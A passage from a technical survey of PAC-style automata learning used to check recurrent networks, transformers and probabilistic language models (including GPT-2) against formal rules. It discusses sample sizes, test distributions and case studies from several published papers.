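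| Procedure | Rules with a violation found | Average time | Average number of network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct random testing | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Interleaving | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 |

Extraction clearly did worst. It used its time to build automata averaging 319 states, compared with 26 for interleaving, and most of that detail was irrelevant to the rule.

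The comparison between interleaving and direct testing is less fair because their sample sizes differed. Interleaving used Angluin's schedule, which starts at about 16,600 strings, while the published algorithm for direct testing requires 16.6 million. Testing that many strings at the average speed of about 3,100 per second would take an hour and a half, so a run that found no violation would reach the time limit.

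Sixteen such ten-minute runs would account for about three quarters of the total time for direct testing. The other 122 runs would then have averaged about 25 seconds, close to the 21 seconds for interleaving, and about 79,000 strings. A test limited to 15,202 strings would therefore have been much faster but would probably have missed some of the violations.

The sample size matters even more in a second experiment, which tested robustness to small changes in the input. Khmelnitsky and colleagues took a string that the network classified correctly and checked whether the network gave the same answer for every string within a certain distance of it. On two simple languages, with ε = δ = 1%, interleaving took 15.7 seconds on average and direct testing took 24.0. Every network passed, so direct testing had to test its full sample. If that sample had 26,492 strings, a sample of 461 would have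 taken about 0.4 seconds and given the same guarantee.

A robustness check also needs its own distribution. About 2.4 million strings differ from a given binary string of 50 symbols in at most five positions. They make up about two in a billion of all binary strings of that length, so under a uniform D every network would meet the criterion. The direct test avoided this by making random changes to the original string.

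In a third experiment, networks had to recognize chains of contacts between people, using data from places such as a hospital and a school. The rule forbade any step between two people who had never met. Direct testing and interleaving each found a violation in all seven networks, in about half a second on average. Extraction also found one in each, but took about 11 minutes. These violations were so common that interleaving had no real speed advantage. Its examples were all two symbols long, which made the mistake easy to see, but six of the seven random examples were also short, with two to seven symbols, and the other had 71.

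**The choice of random strings** also affects how many violations interleaving finds. In the journal version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the first experiment on another computer, with a five-minute limit and three ways of choosing the strings in step 4. Ordinary random strings led to 94 violations. Strings generated from the current hypothesis, both accepted and rejected, led to 109 in less than half the time. A search that favoured strings with network scores close to the threshold led to only 30. Generating strings from the hypothesis is faster but, like the guided tests described earlier, does not directly give a guarantee under the user's own D.

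### From one violation to a family

A random test returns individual strings, whereas a hypothesis can suggest a pattern they share. In one network, interleaving found the violation abcee. The first four symbols, abce, formed a loop in the hypothesis, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried repeating them up to 100 times before the final e. The network accepted all 100 strings, although each one violated the rule.

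They automated this by running the hypothesis and the rule side by side. Suppose a violation is a string uv, and a string x leads from the pair of states reached after u back to the same pair. Then uxv, uxxv and so on lead to the same pair of states as uv, so the rule forbids all of these strings and the hypothesis accepts them. The network may reject some of them, so the program has to run the network on each one.

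Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested 1 to 100 repetitions of each loop and reported a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of the strings were violations. They found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 violations. The longest string in the abcee example has 401 symbols, and a random test would essentially never draw it. Repeating loops takes little computation and can reveal errors on long strings, but only on those that repeat a pattern the hypothesis already contains.

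### Learning the violations themselves

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) apply bounded L* to the set of violations, the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, instead of to the network's language. The program answers a membership query by running the network and the rule on the string. The sampled test compares the hypothesis with answers obtained the same way.

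The program only has to check single strings against the rule, so the rule does not have to be a DFA. It can be a grammar, a short program or another network. In a 2021 follow-up, Mayr and colleagues compared two networks by learning the set of strings on which the networks disagreed. Both networks had passed a check that they accepted only strings from the fifth Tomita grammar, but they were not equivalent, since one of them rejected the empty string. The check could not have revealed this because it only looked for accepted strings outside the grammar.

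If the learned automaton is empty, it accepts nothing, so its error is the probability of a violation under D. If it has also passed its test, then this probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

If the automaton is not empty, the network certainly breaks the rule. L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has returned yes, so the table contains at least one real violation. This conclusion does not depend on ε or δ. The network also certainly breaks the rule if the automaton is empty but fails its test, because the string that made it fail is a violation.

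The other strings that the automaton accepts need not be violations. If violations make up 0.2% of D and ε is 1%, most of the strings that a non-empty automaton accepts may be harmless. A user should therefore run the network on any string taken from the diagram to check whether it is a violation.

These are some of the case studies, with five runs each. The bracket network used ε = δ = 0.5%, and the others used 1%:

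| Network | Rule for accepted strings | Result | Strings in the last test | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Belong to the intended language | No violations | 1,476 | 0.006 s |
| Brackets | Contain only the symbol c | Violations | 1,948 | 5.8 s |
| Cruise control | Brake only after accelerating | No violations | 669 | 0.004 s |
| Shopping site | No purchase with an empty cart | Violations | 891 | 175 s |
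| System logs | No message type absent from normal training logs | Violations | 932 | 555 s |
| System logs | At most five messages of types 4 and 21 | No violations | 600 | 37 s |
| DNA | More A and T than C and G in a certain six-letter window | No violations | 600 | 5.2 s |

For the shopping site, Mayr and colleagues put forbidden sequences into the training data to see whether the method would find them. It found the first violation after about four seconds on average. The automaton showed that the network accepted a purchase from an empty cart whenever the user had opened a session and listed the products. Extracting an automaton for the whole network took 36 seconds on average, and learning this one took longer.

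The log network had to tell normal system logs from abnormal ones. It never accepted an abnormal log in a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, but the check found that it accepted some logs containing message types that never occurred in the normal training logs. The automaton showed, for example, that the network could miss such a message in one of the first two positions.

### When learning adds nothing

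Until the program finds a violation, L* proposes the automaton that accepts nothing, as in the secret-prefix example. If the random test finds no violation, the run ends, and the method has done the same as direct random testing apart from its first few queries on the empty string and the single symbols.

This applies to every empty result that passes its test. The reported sample sizes are consistent with this. They are 600 and 669 in every run, the second and third values in Angluin's schedule for ε = δ = 1%. An empty result requires only one test, so the program seems to have started counting its tests at a number above one. A single direct test would need 461 strings.

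Mayr and colleagues report that the method is usually much faster than extraction when the rule holds. It could also check the DNA network, for which every extraction had run out of time. But they compared it only with extraction, and direct random testing would have been just as fast.

Learning the violations does not help to find the first one either, unless the initial queries include it. In the example with 20 b's, this method would have to draw the forbidden string at random, whereas interleaving derives it from what L* has learned about the network. Learning the violations helps afterwards, when L* uses the first one to find and describe others.

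Results for a second bracket network, with two kinds of brackets, show how much the outcome of a check can depend on which strings are drawn. This network classified 99.646% of its validation strings correctly, and Mayr and colleagues checked it against its own grammar. At ε = δ = 0.5%, one of five runs found a violation and four found none. This would be expected if about 0.015% of the test strings were violations, far below the tolerance. The four runs that found none were therefore within the guarantee, although the network did break the rule.

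An empty result is also more informative when the rule forbids more of the sampled strings. In the DNA example, the program drew random sequences of 50 letters. If all four letters are equally likely, about 66% of these sequences lack the required majority of A and T, and the network had to reject nearly all of that 66% to pass.

The second rule for system logs may have been a much weaker test. If the strings have ten symbols chosen uniformly from 29 message types, only about two in 100,000 contain more than five messages of types 4 and 21 combined. A sample of 600 strings then has about a 1% chance of including any forbidden string, so a network that accepted every log would pass 99% of the time. A user can check for this by counting the forbidden strings in the sample, without running the network.

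## Transformers, nested languages and models that output probabilities

A sampled equivalence test needs only the network's output on each string, so it works for transformers exactly as it does for recurrent networks. The search through hidden states is harder to transfer because it follows a recurrent network's state vector from one symbol to the next. A transformer has no such vector and can attend directly to all earlier symbols.

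### Searching a transformer's activations

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, replace the state vector with the transformer's activations after it reads the string, taken just before the layer that produces the output scores. The search then follows the method of Weiss and colleagues, checking shorter strings first. This equivalence test draws no random strings and has no ε or δ.

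Three one-layer transformers were trained for each of seven regular languages, on strings of 32 symbols. The task was to predict the state of the intended automaton, so the extraction produced Moore machines, which resemble DFAs but can give each state any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". It recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs, each time within about 0.3 seconds.

Two of the 19 successes were for parity, which the transformers had not learned properly. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only about half the time. On average, they first disagreed after about 18 symbols. With a stopping probability of 0.05, about 38% of random strings are longer than that, so a sampled test would probably have rejected the two-state machine within a few draws. L* would then have kept adding states, as it did in the third parity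 run, which returned a large machine at the 30-second limit.

In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, all three networks failed completely near the end of the test strings, yet the extracted machines predicted the networks' outputs perfectly. No training string reached the dead state, so the networks had not learned it, and the extracted machines lacked it too. If D had produced only strings of 1s, a sampled test could not have distinguished these networks from correct ones.

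### Encoding nested strings as trees

No DFA can recognize balanced brackets at every depth, but a visibly pushdown grammar can. In such a grammar, each symbol always opens a bracket, always closes one, or always does neither. Barbot and colleagues introduced VPL*, which learns these grammars from recurrent networks and searches their hidden states for counterexamples. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine replace that search with a test on random trees, which makes the method usable on transformers.

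Let a be an opening bracket and b a closing one. The encoding has two rules:

- The empty string becomes a single leaf, □.
- A string aubv, in which this b closes the first a, becomes a node a with two children. The left child is the tree for u. The right child is a node b, whose only child is the tree for v.

In aabb, the last b closes the first a, so u is ab and v is empty. The tree for ab is a(□, b(□)), and the whole tree is therefore

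a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

Reading the letters from the root down, left before right, gives aabb again.

A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and its children's states. Two states are enough to recognize balanced brackets at any depth, one for a balanced string and one for a closing bracket followed by a balanced string. The automaton rejects everything else. It does not have to count brackets, because the tree already shows which ones belong together.

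The learner is a version of L* for trees. Its equivalence test draws trees from D, using Angluin's sample sizes, and the PAC proof stays the same.

### Why strings no longer suffice

Each balanced string has exactly one encoding, so a program that needs only balanced strings could draw strings and convert them to trees. But the learner also queries trees that break the encoding rules. The tree a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) has a closing bracket on the wrong side but still gives the string aabb. The tree a(a(□, b(□)), □) gives aab, which is unbalanced.

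The original VPL* rejects both trees without running the network. This loses no information about aabb, because its proper tree already records the network's answer, but it leaves out what the network does with aab.

Da Silva and Yovine developed a hybrid version that runs the network on unbalanced strings and passes the network's outputs to the learner. The string aab corresponds to five different trees, and no rule picks one as its encoding. The learner treats these trees as separate entries, so the test has to sample trees.

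They also added a side check to the original version. It runs the network on the unbalanced inputs that come up but does not pass the answers to the learner. These are the results:

| Target | Version | States | Unbalanced inputs tried | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | both | 1 to 4 each | 24,228 in total | 0 |
| Accepts every string | original | 2 | 684 | 684 |
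| Accepts every string | hybrid | 21 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Balanced, or balanced after one extra closing bracket | original | 2 | 708 | 134 |
| Balanced, or balanced after one extra closing bracket | hybrid | 12 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | original | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | hybrid | 53 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

For the transformer, the original version returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. Its two rules are that a balanced string is either empty or has the form (u)v, where u and v are balanced. Yet the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced inputs in the original version's run and 9,535 of the 12,001 in the hybrid run. Of those 9,535, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

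These figures do not give the transformer's error rate on unbalanced strings, because the learner chose the inputs, and in the hybrid version accepted inputs led it to ask about many more. Several inputs can also be different trees for the same string. Still, a single accepted unbalanced string proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with these brackets matches the transformer exactly.

### What the tree distribution covers

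The two-rule grammar passed its test at ε = δ = 5%, which is consistent with the PAC guarantee. D included unbalanced trees, but the program labelled them "reject" without running the transformer. The test therefore compared the grammar with the program's own rule on those trees, so the guarantee does not cover how the transformer behaves on them.

A test on plain strings would have given a very different result. Of all strings of 20 brackets, 98.4% are unbalanced. If the transformer accepted even a tenth of these, the test would refute the grammar after only about ten draws on average. A user should therefore check which inputs D produces and whether the network itself supplies the answer for each one.

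Da Silva and Yovine assume "uniform sampling" over trees but do not define it. As with strings, infinitely many trees cannot all be equally likely. The transformer experiment limits the depth to five, which leaves about 1.13 billion trees if a single leaf counts as depth zero. Only 22 of them encode balanced strings, so if all these trees were equally likely, the test would almost never draw a balanced string.

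A program could instead build each tree from the root by choosing □, a or b with equal probability at every node. Without a depth limit, about 35% of the trees would encode balanced strings, but nearly all of these would encode the empty string. The string ab would account for 1.2% of all trees, and all longer balanced strings together for about 0.1%.

The learner can still find the right grammar this way, because the counterexample ab can be enough to work out both rules. If ab turned up in the first test, the second would use 88 trees, which would have about an 8.5% chance of including a longer balanced string. Finding the correct grammar would then be weak evidence that the transformer handles deep nesting. The comparison of the two versions has a similar weakness. They agreed on every balanced string in a sample of 200 trees, but the sample may have contained very few longer than ab.

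### When two probability distributions disagree

After each string, a language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol and for stopping, rather than accepting or rejecting the string. The matching kind of automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), in which each state has one such distribution.

A network's probabilities usually vary slightly from one string to the next, so requiring exact equality would make almost every string a counterexample. The user has to decide which differences matter. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, compare several rules, including these:

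| Rule | Two distributions agree if |
|---|---|
| Tolerance t | no symbol's probability differs by more than t |
| Quantization κ | each symbol's two probabilities fall into the same one of κ equal intervals |
| Top r | they have the same r most likely symbols |
| Rank r | they also have these r symbols in the same order |

Even a small tolerance can accept two very different distributions. For example, with an alphabet of 20 symbols, one distribution might divide its probability equally among the first ten symbols and the other among the last ten. Each symbol's probability differs by only 0.1, so the two distributions agree at t = 0.1, although no symbol is possible under both.

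Small differences in symbol probabilities also compound along a string. If the model gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives it 0.6, the automaton gives a string of 20 such symbols about 38 times the probability that the model does.

L* has a further problem with tolerances. At t = 0.1, a probability of 0.40 agrees with 0.48, and 0.48 agrees with 0.56, but 0.40 does not agree with 0.56. The table's rows may then group into states in several ways. Quantization gives a unique grouping, but it separates 0.399 from 0.401 if an interval ends at 0.4.

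Carrasco and colleagues also show that a simple approximation may exist even when the model has infinitely many distinct states. In their example, the alphabet has one symbol, and the model gives it probability 0.4 after strings of some lengths and 0.6 after others. At t = 0.15, a one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 agrees with the model everywhere. But if the lengths that give 0.4 are spaced ever further apart, infinitely many strings are pairwise distinguishable, because 0.4 and 0.6 differ by more than t, and a learner that tried to separate all of these strings would never finish.

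### How the guarantee changes

A string drawn from D is now a counterexample if the model's and the automaton's distributions after it disagree under the chosen rule. The proof uses only the probability that a draw reveals a disagreement, so Angluin's sample sizes still apply. With probability at least 1 − δ, a run that stops returns an automaton that disagrees with the model after at most a fraction ε of strings drawn from D.

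With a tolerance rule, differences of up to t never count, however common they are. Larger differences can be of any size, but they may occur after at most a fraction ε of strings.

A program can also compare the distributions after every prefix of each string. The complete strings are independent draws, although their prefixes are not. If the test passes, ε limits the share of strings on which the distributions disagree after at least one prefix, which is a stronger guarantee for the same number of strings.

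Some models output only the probability of a complete string. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) presents a learner that infers next-symbol probabilities from these string probabilities, and reports low errors with relatively few states on trained networks. *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) also addresses extracting PDFAs.

### Where the test strings come from

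A language model defines a probability distribution over strings, unlike a network that only accepts or rejects them. A program can sample test strings by drawing each symbol from the model's probabilities until the model ends the string. This produces the strings that matter most in use, but it may miss strings that the automaton generates often and the model almost never generates.

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore sampled strings from both the network and the automaton, and checked every prefix. It used at most 500 samples per test and did not set ε or δ. If a single test of 500 independent strings finds no disagreement, the error on the mixture of the two sources is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence. If half the strings came from each source, the error on the network's own strings is then at most 1.2%.

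For networks trained on small PDFAs, the method recovered the exact structure for adaptations of all seven Tomita grammars and for three languages that require unlimited memory of earlier symbols. But on ten networks trained on data from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol, only one automaton passed the test at t = 0.1.

That automaton had a single state, so it made the same prediction after every string. Its most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. With 20 symbols in the alphabet, a tolerance of t = 0.1 was evidently too lenient. More test strings would have helped little, because differences within the tolerance never count as errors. With t = 0.05 and no cut-offs for rare continuations, the extraction produced an automaton with 152 states and an error of 9.3%. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large t and reducing it if the automaton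 passes too quickly.

The method also did worse than a much simpler one, n-grams (tables of short symbol sequences), on six of the ten SPiCe networks, which were trained on data from areas such as natural language and biology. The n-grams wrongly predicted the network's most likely next symbol in 8% to 44% of cases, compared with 30% to 65% for the extracted automata.

Sampling from a language model may also never stop. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, give an example in which the program may choose only between the two most likely options at each step, which removes the option to stop in one state. Finite strings then have a total probability of only 30%, although the original automaton always stops eventually. A test that samples from such a model needs a length limit, and its guarantee must account for that limit.

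### PAC tests for probabilistic automata

In *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022) replaced tolerance with quantization and the table with a tree. In their experiments, the resulting algorithm was orders of magnitude more efficient than one that clusters rows. They used known PDFAs as targets, so they could answer equivalence queries exactly.

A year later, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, applied the method to networks with a sampled test. They used Angluin's sample sizes with ε = δ = 5%, and drew the test strings from the training data, with repetition. One network was an LSTM trained on 1,400 human TATA boxes, the short DNA patterns mentioned earlier. All four extractions passed their final test:

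| Rule for agreement | States | Equivalence tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with 10 intervals | 811 | 102 | 328 s |
| Same ranking of all symbols | 299 | 86 | 130 s |
| Same most likely symbol | 79 | 55 | 66 s |
| Same answer to whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G | 54 | 54 | 71 s |

Rules that preserved less detail produced smaller automata. A user who needs only the most likely symbol can therefore get an automaton about a tenth the size of the one quantization produces.

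However, the guarantee covers only the training data, because D gives every other string zero probability, and it allows errors on 5% of that data. By the sample-size formula, the 102nd test uses 1,474 strings, more than the 1,400 in the training set. Checking each training sequence once would have taken fewer runs and shown whether the automaton and the network agree on all of them. A TATA box has six letters, so even checking all 5,461 strings of up to six letters would have been practical.

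Extraction was much harder for a second LSTM, trained on 4,800 normal system logs, and every run reached the 10,000-second limit. The unfinished automaton disagreed with the network on 3% of 1,000 test logs with three quantization intervals and on 62% with ten. Three intervals are a lenient standard for 30 symbols, since all probabilities below one third count as equal. The test logs also came from the available data, so the error on new logs may be higher.

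Mayr and colleagues also compared two transformers, one with 27,000 parameters and one with 6.5 million, trained on malicious web requests. Both predicted the next character with more than 97% accuracy. The program learned one model's outputs and marked every string on which the two models had different most likely next characters. Within the 60-second limit, it found that the empty string was one of these, meaning that the models differed on the most likely first character of a request. This proves that the models differ, whatever ε and δ are. Automata extracted from either transformer still had high errors after 12,000 seconds.

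### Extraction from GPT-2

In a 2024 study of constrained generation, Carrasco and colleagues applied PDFA extraction to the language model GPT-2. They used a small automaton to restrict which symbols GPT-2 could produce, and the learner extracted a PDFA for the combination rather than for GPT-2 as a whole.

The test strings came from random walks through the current hypothesis, following only transitions with positive probability. If the hypothesis and the model differ, some string that both can produce reveals the difference, so these walks can in principle find a counterexample, but they may take a very long time if the hypothesis gives that string little probability. The study does not state ε or δ.

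One experiment asked which subjects GPT-2 would name after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", allowing the two most likely answers. The results depended on how the program split text into tokens, the units that GPT-2 reads:

| Sentence | Words encoded with a leading space | Words encoded without it |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
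| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

The extracted automaton therefore describes GPT-2 together with a particular tokenization and sampling rule. An automaton that passes an equivalence test under one tokenization may still fail under the other.

In another experiment, GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. Carrasco and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the extracted PDFA, and found no significant difference between the two samples using standard statistical tests. With samples of this size, one of these tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can easily miss a difference of one percentage point in the share of numbers below a given value.

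The match was worse when GPT-2 could use all 994 of its numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. The difference was still not significant when the numbers were sorted into ten equal ranges, but it was highly significant with 20. The PDFA had therefore reproduced the first digit well but not the finer distribution.
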